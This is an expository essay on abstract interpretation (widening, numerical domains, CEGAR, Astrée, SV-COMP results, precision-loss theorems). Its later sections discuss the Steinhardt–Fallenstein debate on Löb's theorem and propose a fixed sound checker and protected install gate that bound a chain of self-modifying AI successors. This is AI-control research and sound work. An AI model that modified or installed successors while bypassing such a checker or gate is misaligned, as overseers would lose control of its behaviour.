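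Applying F# repeatedly from ⊥ gives [0, 0], [0, 3], [0, 6] and so on, reaching [0, 102] after 35 rounds. With a limit of a billion instead of 100, it would take more than 300 million rounds. Without any limit, the interval would grow forever.

The Cousots got around this with an operation called widening, written ∇, which compares the old interval with the new one, keeps each bound that still holds and replaces the others with −∞ or ∞. For the controller, [0, 0] ∇ [0, 3] = [0, ∞). Applying F# again gives [0, 102], which lies inside [0, ∞), so [0, ∞) is an abstract post-fixpoint and the analysis can stop. This proves that the total is never negative. The controller stops only when the total is at least 100, so the final total lies in [100, ∞).

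A widening must meet two conditions. First, x ∇ y must cover both x and y. Second, a sequence in which each xₖ₊₁ is xₖ ∇ yₖ₊₁ must stop changing after finitely many rounds, whatever the y values are. Intervals meet the second condition because each bound of a nonempty interval can move only once, so 1,000 variables at one loop head allow at most 2,000 moves. When the sequence stops changing, xₖ ∇ F#(xₖ) = xₖ, so by the first condition F#(xₖ) ⊑ xₖ. The analysis therefore always ends at a post-fixpoint. The Cousots presented this work in 1976.

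Some tools avoid widening by giving up soundness, as bounded model checking does. Cousot and Cousot's 2014 survey mentions commercial products that follow each loop for only two passes. On the controller, such a tool would never reach a total above 6.

Widening left the controller's total without an upper limit, but the analyser can recover one. Since R is a fixpoint, any description a that covers R satisfies R = F(R) ⊆ F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F#(a)). So F#(a) also covers R, and it may be more precise. Applying F# to [0, ∞) gives [0, 102], and applying it again changes nothing. The final total must therefore lie in [100, 102].

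This downward sequence can also be very long or infinite, so the Cousots added an operation called narrowing to cut it short. The usual narrowing for intervals replaces infinite bounds with finite ones but leaves finite bounds unchanged. Narrowing has to stop the descent early rather than speed it up, because an operation that jumped downwards the way widening jumps upwards might pass below R and leave out states that the program can reach.

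Narrowing does not always recover the bounds that widening loses. In an example from Xavier Rival's 2026 lecture at the École Normale Supérieure, a variable x starts at 0 in an endless loop. Each pass adds 1 to x if it is below 10,000 and otherwise flips its sign, so x stays between −10,000 and 10,000. Plain widening gives no bounds on x at the loop head. Applying F# again recovers the upper bound of 10,000 but not the lower one, because adding 1 to a range with no lower bound gives another range with no lower bound.

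Rival's lecture uses three refinements to get the exact range. First, the analyser tries chosen thresholds as bounds before going to infinity. The threshold here is 9,999, which it takes from the test in the program. Second, it alternates widening with ordinary joins. Third, it does not widen just after entering a branch for the first time.

Widening can also produce a less precise result from a more precise input. For example, [0, 8] ∇ [0, 9] = [0, ∞), while [0, 9] ∇ [0, 9] = [0, 9], so starting from the smaller interval gives the larger result. Rival presents a proof by Patrick Cousot that, in a domain where descriptions can keep growing forever, every widening has this property if it covers both its arguments and satisfies x ∇ x = x. Making one part of an analyser more precise may therefore stop the analyser from proving something it used to prove. Cousot and Cousot wrote in 2014 that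 designing good widenings was still an art.

### What the numerical domains can prove

Interval analysis narrows the controller's final total to 100, 101 or 102. If the specification requires exactly 102, the verdict is "unknown".

The congruence domain describes a number by its remainder after division, as in "a multiple of 3" or "4 more than a multiple of 10". For the controller, the analysis starts with 0 and joins this with 3 to get the multiples of 3. Adding 3 to a multiple of 3 gives another multiple of 3, so the analysis stops without widening. Congruences alone cannot show that the total is never negative or that it has an upper limit, because the multiples of 3 go on forever in both directions.

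Together, the two domains determine the answer, 102, because it is the only multiple of 3 in [100, 102]. An analyser can combine them in a reduced product, which keeps a description from each domain and uses each to refine the other. At the loop head, the multiples of 3 in [0, 102] are exactly the 35 totals the controller reaches, so the combined description contains no spurious values.

Signs, intervals and congruences describe each variable separately, which takes little computation but loses every relation between variables. In the program that divides a by b, for instance, the sign domain can express that the remainder r is never negative but cannot prove it, because the proof needs the relation r ≥ b. Miné shows that an analysis with polyhedra keeps this relation and proves both that r is never negative and that r is less than b when the loop ends.

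Polyhedra are sets defined by linear inequalities of the form a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ c. They can express many useful relations, but in practice their memory use grows exponentially with the number of variables. In *The Octagon Abstract Domain*, Miné introduced a compromise that allows only constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ c. With two variables, these constraints describe a shape with at most eight sides, which gives the domain its name.

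Miné's example is a random walk. The program moves a position `a` one step left or right, `m` times, and then uses `a` as an index into an array that runs from `−m` to `m`. To prove that the index stays inside the array, the analyser has to show that `−m ≤ a ≤ m`. The value of `m` is unknown when the analysis runs, so no interval with fixed ends is enough. An octagon analysis finds that `a` lies between `−i` and `i` after `i` steps, and the bound follows because `i` never exceeds `m`.

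Octagons need less computation because their constraints can be combined by adding their bounds. If x − y ≤ 2 and y − z ≤ 3, then x − z ≤ 5, just as the total length of two connected roads is an upper limit on the distance between their ends. The analyser finds the tightest constraints by running a shortest-path algorithm on a table with two rows and two columns for each variable, one of each for x and one for −x. For n variables, the table takes memory proportional to n² and the algorithm takes time proportional to n³.

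When a program adds a single constraint, most of the table is already up to date. Chawdhary, Robbins and King (2016), in *Incrementally Closing Octagons*, give algorithms that update it in time proportional to n², compared with n³ for the original method. Even with the slower method, octagons were fast enough to be used instead of polyhedra in Astrée, the analyser described in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*.

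Adding a variable k that counts the controller's additions shows how the domains differ. The true relation is total = 3k, and k ends at 34. The program never tests k, so the interval analysis widens k to [0, ∞) and cannot recover an upper bound. Octagons cannot express total = 3k, because their constraints cannot multiply a variable by 3, but they can express k ≤ total, which gives k ≤ 102 because the total is at most 102. Polyhedra can express total = 3k directly, which gives k ≤ 34. Such a counter also lets us state a limit on running time as a safety property, "the controller never makes more than 34 additions".

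| Domain | What a description records | Cost with n variables | What it proves about the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | Whether each variable is 0, at least 0 or at most 0 | Proportional to n | The total is never negative |
| Intervals | A lower and an upper bound for each variable | Proportional to n | The total is never negative and never exceeds 102 |
| Congruences | The remainder of each variable after division by some number | Proportional to n | The total is never 50 |
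| Intervals with congruences | Both of the above | Proportional to n | All of the above, and the final total is exactly 102 |
| Octagons | Constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ c | n² memory, n³ time | What intervals prove, and at most 102 additions |
| Polyhedra | Any linear inequalities | Exponential in practice | What octagons prove, and at most 34 additions |

A domain that takes more computation is not always better for a given specification. Polyhedra require far more than intervals with congruences, but an analyser using polyhedra alone cannot prove that the total is never 50, because the polyhedron includes the point where the total is 50 and k is 16⅔. To exclude that point, the analyser must also use the fact that k is a whole number.

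Intervals, octagons and polyhedra also cannot represent a set with a hole in the middle. In an example from Miné, x lies between −10 and 10, and the program divides x by its absolute value y only if x is not 0. The division is always safe, because y can be 0 only when x is. But every interval that contains −10 and 10 also contains 0, so the analysis still allows y = 0 and raises a false alarm.

Running the analysis backwards shows that this alarm is false. The backward analysis starts from y being 0 at the division and computes what must have been true earlier. For y to be 0 there, x must have been 0 just after the program checked that it was not, which is impossible. In more complicated programs, the backward analysis may only narrow down the states that could lead to the error, and a person or another method then has to decide whether the alarm is real.

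## Refining an abstraction, and what precision costs

An analyser can often settle an alarm without human help. It checks whether the program can really follow the suspect run and, if not, uses the failure to choose a finer abstraction. This method is called CEGAR, after the 2000 paper *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues.

### Blocks of states

CEGAR begins by dividing the program's states into blocks, with each state in exactly one block. Under existential abstraction, one block leads to another if some state in the first can step to some state in the second. Every real run then has a matching run through the blocks, so if no run through the blocks reaches a block containing a forbidden state, the program is safe.

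Some runs through the blocks match no real run, because a run may enter a block at one state and leave it from another that the real system could not have reached by then. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If green and yellow form one block called "go", then "go" leads to itself, because green leads to yellow. The abstract light can therefore stay on "go" forever, which the real light never does.

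Suppose a successor controls the temperature of a tank, in whole degrees from 0 to 100, and the specification forbids temperatures of 91 or more. The temperature starts at 60 or below. In that range, the successor may leave it unchanged or raise it by at most 10 degrees per step. Above 60, the successor must lower it by 5 to 15 degrees per step.

With the blocks 0–60 and 61–100, the lower block leads to the upper one because 60 can become 61, and the upper block contains forbidden temperatures. The verdict is therefore "unknown". This is a false alarm, because the successor can enter the upper block only between 61 and 70, and from there the temperature has to go down.

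Splitting the upper block at 90 removes the alarm. The block 0–60 leads only to temperatures from 0 to 70, and 61–90 leads only to temperatures from 46 to 85. No step from either block reaches 91, so the successor is safe.

The proof doesn't depend on which permitted action the successor chooses, or on whether it chooses by a fixed rule, with a neural network or by tossing a coin. The checker only has to establish that every change stays within the permitted range. A few lines of code that clip each requested change could ensure this, assuming the heater does what the code tells it to. The successor can be much cleverer than the system that approves it, as long as it uses that cleverness to choose among permitted actions.

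### The refinement loop

Clarke and colleagues' method runs as follows:

1. Build the first blocks from the conditions that appear in the program and the specification. Two states share a block if they agree on every condition.
2. Look for a run through the blocks from a starting state to a forbidden one. If there is none, the program is safe.
3. Follow that run with real states. Begin with the starting states in the first block and, at each step, keep only the states in the next block that the program can reach from those kept so far. If any states are left at the end, the violation is real.
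4. If no states are left at some point, go back to the last block that still had some. Split it so that the states the program reached are in different blocks from the states that could have continued the run.
5. Return to step 2 with the new blocks.

To illustrate step 1, they take two variables, x and y, that can each be 0, 1 or 2, in a program that tests whether x = y, whether x < y and whether y = 2. These tests divide the nine combinations of values into five blocks. For instance, (0, 0) and (1, 1) share a block because no test distinguishes them.

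Another of their examples shows how step 4 works. A program has twelve states, numbered 1 to 12, in four blocks of three. A suspect run passes through all four blocks, but the only state it can reach in the third block is 9, and no step leads from 9 to the fourth block. The abstract run continued only because state 7, in the same block as 9, has a step to the fourth. States 7 and 9 must therefore go into different blocks, while state 8 can go with either.

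The tank example involves the same kind of choice. The suspect run reaches 61–70 and would need to reach 91–100, so the split must separate these two ranges, but 71–90 can go with either. Splitting at 90 groups 71–90 with the temperatures the run reaches. Clarke and colleagues' rule groups such leftover states with the other side, here 91–100, so it splits at 70. That also works, because 61–70 leads only to 46–65. If the successor could raise the temperature by 31 degrees in one step, step 3 would instead find a real violation, from 60 to 91.

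Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the split with the fewest new blocks is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Their rule is fast and always removes the false run, but it may create more blocks than necessary. When the program has finitely many states, the loop must end, because each round adds a block and there can't be more blocks than states. In the worst case, every state ends up in its own block, and the abstraction is no smaller than the original state space.

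Some specifications require that something eventually happens, as in "the light always returns to red". A suspect run can then be an endless loop. Clarke and colleagues prove that such a run can be checked against real states by going round the loop only as many times as there are states in its smallest block.

"Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement" reports a test of the method on the design of a Fujitsu multimedia processor. After Fujitsu's engineers had simplified it by hand, the design still had about 10,600 lines of code and 500 registers, and two of the best model checkers of the time failed on it. The paper's tool needed three refinements and found an error that nobody had noticed.

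### Predicates, and refinement that never ends

Software often has infinitely many states, so an analyser can't list the members of each block. Predicate abstraction, which Susanne Graf and Hassen Saïdi introduced in 1997, describes blocks by yes-or-no statements called predicates. For the tank, the predicates "at most 60" and "at most 90" give the three blocks 0–60, 61–90 and 91–100. With n predicates there can be up to 2ⁿ blocks, so 20 can give more than a million.

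To refine a predicate abstraction, the analyser adds predicates, which it commonly finds by interpolation. It writes the first part of a false run as a formula A and the rest as a formula B. The run is impossible, so A and B contradict each other. An interpolant is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B and mentions only variables that appear in both. William Craig proved in 1957 that one always exists in first-order logic.

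In the tank example, A is the claim that the temperature was at most 60 and then rose by at most 10, and B is the claim that the new temperature is at least 91. "At most 70" and "at most 90" are both interpolants, and either completes the proof.

For other programs, refinement may never end. Suppose that x and y start at 0 and a program adds 1 to both, any number of times. It then subtracts 1 from both until x is 0, and the specification requires y to be 0 at the end. To rule out a false run that adds once, the analyser may add the predicates x = 1 and y = 1. The next false run adds twice, so the analyser adds x = 2 and y = 2, and so on. The single predicate x = y would finish the proof, but interpolation is not guaranteed to find it.

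Better ways of choosing predicates can't remove the problem entirely, because refinement that always ended with the right answer would be a sound and complete checker, which can't exist for programs in general. Checking a single run can also be undecidable if the program multiplies whole numbers of unlimited size. A checker for successors therefore has to stop refining and return "unknown" if it has no answer after a fixed amount of work.

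Program size was also an early obstacle. Kroening, Groce and Clarke reported in *Counterexample Guided Abstraction Refinement Via Program Execution* that CEGAR tools had done well in limited domains but were hard to scale to larger programs with complicated data structures.

### Astrée and the Airbus software

The designers of Astrée, the analyser that Airbus used, refined its abstraction by hand in a similar cycle. They examined the false alarms on one family of programs, worked out what the analyser was missing and added a domain or a setting that supplied it. The family consisted of control programs that execute the body of one large loop at every clock tick. Cousot notes that this body typically has millions of lines.

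Astrée tracks an interval for every variable but uses octagons only for small groups of variables that the program uses together, because octagons for all variables would take too much time. Intervals cannot bound the values of digital filters, which smooth sensor readings, so Astrée has a domain of ellipsoids for them. Another domain uses decision trees to connect numbers to the true-or-false variables that control them. Astrée also uses thresholds in its widening.

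*A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (2003) reports results on a program of 132,000 lines of C with about 10,000 global variables. The general-purpose analyser the team started with raised 1,200 false alarms. After the refinements there were 11, and 3 on some versions of the program. Later that year, Astrée analysed the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, also 132,000 lines, in 80 minutes on an ordinary PC and raised no alarms.

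The absence of alarms proved that the software has no run-time errors, such as division by zero, numbers too large for their variables or access outside an array, but not that it flies the aircraft well. The precision also depended on the programs sharing one structure and avoiding features such as recursion and memory allocation during flight. Miné's *Bibliography* (2025) lists later papers that extended this work to space software in 2009, concurrent avionics software in 2015 and car software in 2017.

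The Airbus case suggests that a system that builds successors should build them in one style and refine a checker for that style. It would then do the work of making the checker precise once and use the same checker for many generations.

### What present tools can prove

The yearly Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) tests general-purpose tools. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the latest round, which had 36,402 tasks in C. Each task pairs a program with a property, such as "the program never calls this error function". A tool has 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task.

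The scoring penalises a wrong acceptance more heavily than a false alarm. A correct proof earns 2 points and a correctly reported violation earns 1. A tool loses 16 points if it reports a violation in a correct program and 32 if it claims to prove a faulty one correct. In many categories, a correct answer earns points only if a separate tool confirms the evidence for it.

These were the three medallists across all C tasks:

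| Tool | Tasks solved | Correct programs reported as faulty | Faulty programs "proved" correct | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer | 16,550 | 7 | 3 | 260 |
| CPAchecker | 21,632 | 4 | 0 | 240 |
| Symbiotic | 16,158 | 2 | 3 | 160 |

CPAchecker solved the most tasks, about 59 per cent, but UAutomizer won because the scoring gives each category equal weight and favours proofs. The tools do worse on code taken from real systems, including Linux device drivers and standard Unix utilities. Mopsa, the winner there, solved 1,920 of 4,394 tasks, or 44 per cent.

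The ranking for proofs alone gives a rough idea of how much more processor time extra precision takes. UAutomizer, which uses CEGAR, proved 11,686 programs correct in 200 processor hours. Goblint, which relies mainly on abstract interpretation, proved 10,364 in 24 processor hours. UAutomizer took about eight times as long for 13 per cent more proofs, although the two tools did not succeed on the same tasks. Neither Goblint nor Mopsa, another abstract interpreter, wrongly accepted any programs in this ranking, while UAutomizer wrongly accepted three.

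UAutomizer wrongly accepted three programs, or about one in every 4,000 that it declared correct. If a checker made independent mistakes at that rate, a chain of a hundred approvals would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of containing at least one. The real risk could be higher because the competition's tasks are public and teams can fix their tools after trial runs, whereas nobody has tested the checker on a new successor.

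### Losses that no abstraction avoids

Better engineering can reduce false alarms but cannot eliminate them. Suppose a sound checker that always stops raised false alarms on only finitely many programs. Its designer could list those programs as exceptions, and the checker would then be sound and complete and still always stop, which is impossible. So every such checker wrongly rejects infinitely many safe programs.

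Giacobazzi, Logozzo and Ranzato, in *Analyzing Program Analyses* (2015), study where this loss occurs. Call an analysis lossless on a program if, for every set S of starting states, it gives the best description of the true result:

α(P(S)) = P#(α(S)).

Here P(S) is the set of states the program can end in, P# is the analyser's version of the program, and α gives the most precise description of a set. They show that if an analysis is lossless ("complete", in their terms) on a program and the abstract domain can express the specification exactly, every alarm about that program is real.

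Their first theorem assumes that there are infinitely many states and that a computer can always decide whether a set's description covers a given state. Under these conditions, only two trivial abstractions can be lossless on every program. One records every set of states exactly, and the other describes every set as "anything".

A small program shows why intervals fail. If x is 1, the program sets x to 100, and otherwise it does nothing. If x starts at 0 or 2, it never changes. But the interval for {0, 2} is [0, 2], which includes 1, so the analysis concludes that x may be anything from 0 to 100. If the specification forbids values of 91 or more, this is a false alarm. The general proof constructs a similar program for any other non-trivial abstraction. The program sends a state that the description wrongly includes to a state outside the description.

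Their second theorem is that, for every non-trivial abstraction of this kind, no program can list exactly the programs on which the analysis is lossless, and none can list exactly those on which it loses precision. A mechanical method can take any attempted list of lossless programs and produce a lossless program that the list misses. The set of true statements of arithmetic has the same property. An analyser can therefore confirm that some of its alarms are real, but no general method can do so in every case where the analysis is lossless.

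*A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics* (Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang, 2021) extends Rice's theorem beyond what programs compute to some properties of how they compute it, such as how their running time grows or which invariants hold. If a way of describing programs meets the paper's conditions, every non-trivial property of that description is undecidable. Every decidable over-approximation of such a property contains infinitely many false positives, which cover all the values the description can take. If the property is "violates the specification", the over-approximation is the set of programs that a sound checker rejects. So for every safe behaviour, the checker rejects some program with that behaviour.

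These theorems do not show that false alarms will be common on the programs a system would build. Abstractions that are lossless everywhere are rare, so *Local Completeness in Abstract Interpretation*, by Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues, requires precision only on particular inputs. This is closer to what a checker of successors needs, because it checks one particular program whose possible starting states are known.

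### The same behaviour with different verdicts

Every safe behaviour can be implemented by some program that the checker rejects, so the verdict depends on how the code is written as well as on what it does. Giacobazzi and colleagues give an example of two programs that both set y to 2 and z to 3. The first then sets x to y × z, and the second sets x to y × (z − 1) + y. Both give x = 6.

Suppose the specification requires x to be positive, and the analyser can describe a number only as negative, zero, positive or "any number". In the first program, a positive number times a positive number is positive, so the verdict is "satisfies". In the second, the analyser cannot determine whether z − 1 is zero or positive, and the only description that covers both is "any number". The product and the sum are then also "any number", so the verdict is "unknown".

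The loss occurs because the analyser handles one operation at a time and does not record how the values are related. In another of their examples, x lies between 1 and 2 and a program computes x + x × (−1). The answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [1, 2] + [−2, −1] = [−1, 1].

*Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient-Guided, Adaptable Abstract Interpretation* (2025) describes a way to recover some of this precision. Most analysers have one fixed rule for computing the effect of an instruction. The paper's method replaces that rule with a family of possible results, all sound, and searches the family for more precise ones. A user can run the search longer to get a tighter bound without risking soundness.

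A programmer can also write code that loses less precision when analysed. Giacobazzi and colleagues show that, contrary to a common belief in the field, combining the results of different branches never causes a loss by itself. Losses come from assignments and tests. If a program counts down from 9 by ones until x is no longer positive, it ends at 0, and interval analysis finds exactly 0. If it counts down by twos, it ends at −1, but the best result interval analysis can give is [−1, 0]. The interval for x inside the loop includes 0, which the program never reaches, and the test that ends the loop doesn't exclude it.

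Their proof rules show that if an analysis loses no precision at each assignment and test, it loses none on the whole program. *Elusive but Coverable* (2026) also gives program transformations, which it calls "code repair", that remove the loss for given inputs. The reverse transformations make a program harder to analyse and are related to obfuscation, which means deliberately writing code that is hard to understand. The scope for obfuscation is wide, because Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues (2020) show in *Abstract Extensionality* that for any non-trivial abstraction, the programs on which it loses precision form a Turing-complete class, meaning they can compute anything that programs in general can.

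This dependence on style is mostly an inconvenience for a system that builds its own successor, since the system can rewrite a rejected program and try again. But a harmless-looking edit can also make the checker reject a program it had approved, so the system has to check every version afresh. If the checker is sound, obfuscation can cause a wrong rejection but not a wrong acceptance, no matter how clever the code's author is.

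### Analysers that give up soundness

Many analysers give up soundness on purpose. They may cut loops short, as bounded model checkers do, and may also ignore parts of a programming language that are hard to model. This makes them faster, lets them work on code that sound tools can't handle, and means they can focus on the errors that programmers are most likely to fix. The trade is often sensible for a company with a large codebase that changes every hour.

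If an unsound analyser raises no alarm, the program may still violate its specification in a way that the analyser ignores. Unsound analysers commonly ignore code that creates and runs new code, which is very hard to bound soundly. Programmers of ordinary software can often accept this gap, but a system that rewrites itself may depend on running code it has created.

Giving up soundness does not guarantee fewer false alarms either. SV-COMP's *15th Competition on Software Verification* (2026) lists a score of −131,447 for Infer, an unsound analyser developed at Facebook, in a category where the maximum is 23,331. Infer scored −104,028 on a group of 6,789 correct programs in that category. A tool can lose points on a correct program only by reporting a violation, which loses it 16 points, so Infer must have wrongly reported violations in at least 6,502 of them. Infer was not designed for this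 competition, and these results do not measure its usefulness to programmers at Facebook.

Language models are also unsound analysers. In *Can LLMs Formally Reason as Abstract Interpreters for Program Analysis?*, Mitchell, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to do interval analysis on 22 competition programs. The models followed the general method but made logical errors, especially on complicated program structures. Current models are far stronger, but nobody has to trust the bounds a model proposes, because a checker can test whether they form a post-fixpoint.

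An unsound analyser can also help reject successors early, although only a sound checker can approve one. If the unsound analyser finds a forbidden action and can give the inputs that lead to it, the system can replay that run in a simulation and reject the successor without spending hours on a proof.

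## Whether bounding a successor avoids Löb's theorem

A chain of successors can stay inside a proved bound without any of them trusting its own proof system, as long as each one has to pass the same fixed checker before it runs. The checker must then stay unchanged, and the chain must exclude every design the checker can't analyse. Most pieces of this argument appeared in the comments on Luke Muehlhauser's LessWrong post *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery* (2013).

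### Steinhardt's proposal

Muehlhauser's post listed the probabilistic logic of Christiano and colleagues as an idea researchers could have found decades earlier. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student who had worked on verification for robotics, replied that MIRI was overselling it. The usual motivation for the work was Löb's theorem, and Steinhardt doubted that the theorem would be an obstacle for a real AI. People predict their own behaviour fairly well without having solved the Löbian problem, and program analysts routinely prove facts about programs even though the general problem is undecidable.

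Benja Fallenstein replied under the name Benya. Muehlhauser's interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013) describes Fallenstein as a Bristol University researcher who had attended two MIRI workshops. Fallenstein thought the example of program analysis missed the point, because nobody who understands Rice's theorem thinks it rules out program analysis. The success of program analysis is therefore no evidence about Löb's theorem, which concerns an AI that must rely on the soundness of its own proofs.

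Steinhardt then made a concrete proposal. Imagine a program that runs in a loop. A function called `chooseAction` picks an action, a second function works out the next state of the world, and a third computes its utility, a number for how good that state is. The program wants to replace `chooseAction` with `chooseAction2`. Before doing so it must prove that, after some finite time, the new version's utility will always be higher than the old version's would have been. His case that it can do this runs roughly as follows:

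1. No procedure can judge every possible `chooseAction2`, but the program only has to judge the ones it proposes.
2. It can propose ones that are easy to analyse.
3. For these, it can divide the states of the world into finitely many pieces and over-approximate the transitions between them, which leaves a finite model that a checker can always decide.
4. Models like this are precise enough to allow capable successors.
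5. So the program can modify itself and remain stable.

Steinhardt also offered a more general version, in which every modification must come with a proof that it is safe.

### Objections to each step

Fallenstein proved that Steinhardt's condition is undecidable in general, but accepted that this is no obstacle to judging particular proposals. For the proof, suppose some function f satisfies the condition and some procedure decides whether any given function does. Let `chooseAction2` run that procedure on its own source code. If the procedure returns yes, `chooseAction2` copies the old `chooseAction`, so it never outperforms it and fails the condition. If the procedure returns no, `chooseAction2` does what f does and satisfies the condition. Either way the procedure is wrong. But Fallenstein pointed out that a giant look-up table could decide the condition for every program below a certain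 length, and that MIRI's work on the Löbian obstacle had nothing to do with getting around undecidability.

Choosing programs for ease of analysis has plenty of support in practice. One commenter on *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*, who had a background in program semantics, called Rice's theorem the field's worst obstacle. Researchers usually get around it by designing restricted languages, including ones in which every program stops. Another commenter, JGWeissman, described how .NET, Microsoft's platform for running programs, worked at the time. A verifier tracked which types of value could be in the program's working memory at each instruction, and the platform refused to run code that failed the check unless someone had explicitly trusted it. Compilers for languages such as C# normally produced only code that passed.

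A system choosing its successor could treat its checker as those compilers treated the verifier, and pick a design the checker can handle. It would then avoid the analyst's usual problem of making sense of whatever a programmer wrote. The software on the Airbus A340 shows how much this can help, since its programmers kept to a restricted style and Astrée raised no alarms. Certified training applies the same idea to neural networks by training them to be easy to bound.

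Steinhardt's finite model needs slightly more work than he described, because his condition concerns what eventually happens and so is not a safety property. A checker can follow the old and new programs side by side and divide the pairs of world states into blocks. A run can enter a block more than once only if the block lies on a cycle in the graph of transitions. So if the new program's utility is higher than the old program's throughout every reachable block that lies on a cycle, then from some point on it is always higher.

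JGWeissman, who had written a verifier similar to the one in .NET, raised a different worry about such models. The human author had worked out the structure of the proof, and the verifier only filled in the details. JGWeissman argued that an AI restricted to structures people had prepared would have huge gaps in its abilities. The parent partly answers this objection if it invents the description itself, because the checker then only has to test whether that description is a post-fixpoint. But the description must use the checker's own abstract domain, so the parent can't use a wholly new kind of invariant, even if it invents one.

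Whether bounded successors can be capable enough is harder to judge. Steinhardt anticipated the objection that they would be severely hampered, and replied that analysts had used these techniques with great success on fairly complex systems. Fallenstein doubted that the techniques extend to the cases that matter most. A distant descendant of today's AI might run on whole solar systems of computing hardware, and its builders would want to know that none of its simulations accidentally contains suffering beings. Reasoning such as "this variable goes down on every pass, so the loop ends" seems far removed from a proof of that. But much of the difficulty is in specifying this property, and a proof in a stronger logic would need the same specification.

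### From one replacement to a million

The largest gap is between showing that one replacement is safe and showing that a long chain of replacements stays safe. Steinhardt's loop contains no step in which `chooseAction2` replaces itself, so his model doesn't cover the second replacement. Fallenstein asked about the millionth AI, which the 999,999th will build on principles that the first AI's builders don't understand. The builders want to argue that the millionth AI must be safe without reasoning in detail about its design. Their argument would be that the 999,999th AI builds only safe AIs because the 999,998th built it and builds only safe AIs, and so on back to the first. The first AI isn't smart enough to understand the millionth either, so it needs the same argument.

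Fallenstein observed that Steinhardt's version with proofs looks safe to us because we believe that whatever the proof system proves is true, a belief called the reflection principle. The first AI can't use this principle to approve the second in the same way that we use it to approve the first.

Fallenstein also thought that informal reasoning could not provide enough confidence for a long chain. Suppose a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes to itself while keeping its values. To have an even chance of making a billion changes without a mistake, it must keep the chance of a mistake on each one below about 7 in 10 billion, if mistakes are independent. Formally verified proof was the only way Fallenstein knew to reach that reliability for most of the changes.

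JGWeissman asked whether program analysis would let an optimiser predict that its later decisions will be good. Steinhardt replied that an analyser can take any code as input and that its own code is not a special case. This is true but answers a narrower question, because an analyser could prove that its own code never reads memory it has not reserved without proving that every program it accepts is safe. In JGWeissman's summary, analysers avoid Löb's theorem because they are not generally powerful and do not assert their own soundness.

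Steinhardt suggested that Gödel's theorem is the stronger obstacle, so whatever overcomes it also overcomes Löb's. JGWeissman was willing to grant this, but denied that analysers overcome Gödel's theorem. JGWeissman argued that they cope with it by giving up on some programs, which doesn't help anyone trust a later reasoner.

The discussion ended without settling the matter, and Steinhardt said he would talk to Christiano in person. He tentatively agreed that he was ultimately hoping for a kind of reasoning closer to ours that would avoid Löb's theorem and still be safe enough for self-modification. His proposal seems to offer a different answer, because its analysers can be useful in a chain without asserting their own soundness.

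### One fixed checker for the whole chain

Another commenter came close to this answer with a thought experiment about an AI that controls a robot arm in a box. The box contains a puppy, ingredients for a cake and a red button that kills the puppy. A safety module, assumed to have no bugs, vetoes any plan with a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. The designers then let the AI rewrite its own code, including the safety module, as long as the module approves each rewrite. Someone replied that the AI would be safe but unable to improve itself effectively, because the module was not designed with self-modification in mind. The commenter who proposed the example asked whether the module would really veto replacing one sorting algorithm with a faster one, but nobody answered in detail.

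The module needs a rule for judging a change to the program, and it gets one if the running program counts as part of the state. Let a state consist of the text p of the running program, the contents m of its memory and the state w of the world outside. Any data that a program inherits, such as trained weights, counts as part of its text, so every program starts with the same blank memory m₀. Some blocks of world states are safe. A checker A reads the text of a program, always stops within a fixed time, and accepts p only after finding a set E of pairs (m, w) for which:

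1. E contains (m₀, w) for every safe w.
2. In every pair in E, w is safe.
3. From any pair in E, one step of p either leads to another pair in E with p still running, or starts a program that A accepts, with blank memory and the world in a safe state.

Call E the envelope of p. A is sound if every program it accepts really has an envelope with these properties.

Let G be the set of all states (p, m, w) in which A accepts p and (m, w) lies in the envelope of p. The designers run A on the first program and start that program in a safe world, so the chain begins in G. If a step leaves the same program running, the state stays in that program's envelope. If a step installs a new program q, then A accepts q, q's memory is blank and the world is safe, so the new state lies in q's envelope. No step leads out of G, so G is a post-fixpoint and contains every state the chain can reach. The world therefore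 stays safe however many replacements occur.

To check the third property, A must establish that p installs only programs that A accepts. A can do this without predicting itself if only a single protected routine, the gate, can install programs. The gate runs A on the proposed text and does nothing if A rejects it. When A finds a call to the gate in a program, it can apply a built-in rule that, after the call, either the same program continues or an accepted one starts. A must also check that the program can't alter the gate. A commenter on Steinhardt's proposal listed "can only modify these fixed specific parts of its state" among the facts that analysts can prove relatively easily.

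The world also keeps changing while A works. The old program stays in control during that time, so its envelope has to cover the wait. The world may be in a different state by the time the new program starts, but this is not a problem because the first property covers every safe state.

Suppose the successor uses a different sorting algorithm. If a few lines of code limit the arm's movements whatever the planner requests, A can treat the sorted list as an arbitrary list, and the new algorithm passes as easily as the old one. But if safety depends on the list being in order, for example because the arm always carries out the plan at the top, A has to prove that the new algorithm sorts correctly.

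### Why Löb's theorem does not apply

Let T be the theory in which the designers reason, perhaps ZFC. To establish that the chain is safe, they have to prove in T that A is sound and then carry out an elementary induction. The soundness of A is a claim about one particular program, and they can prove it instruction by instruction, as they do for any abstract interpreter. Neither step requires a proof in T that whatever T proves is true.

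The contrast is clearest for a reckless program r. T can prove the statement "if A accepts r, then r is safe" by showing that its first half is false. Because A always stops, T can follow A's computation on r and prove that A rejects r. T can't prove "if T proves that r is safe, then r is safe" in the same way, because proving that T does *not* prove r safe would amount to proving T consistent, as in the chocolate example.

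The successors don't have to prove A sound either. They just can't install anything without the gate running A. This is why an unchanged copy of the system passes, although an agent that must first prove its successor's theory trustworthy could not accept the same copy. A successor could even reason in an inconsistent theory, which might lead it to request a terrible action, but A accepted the successor only after bounding what its requests can do.

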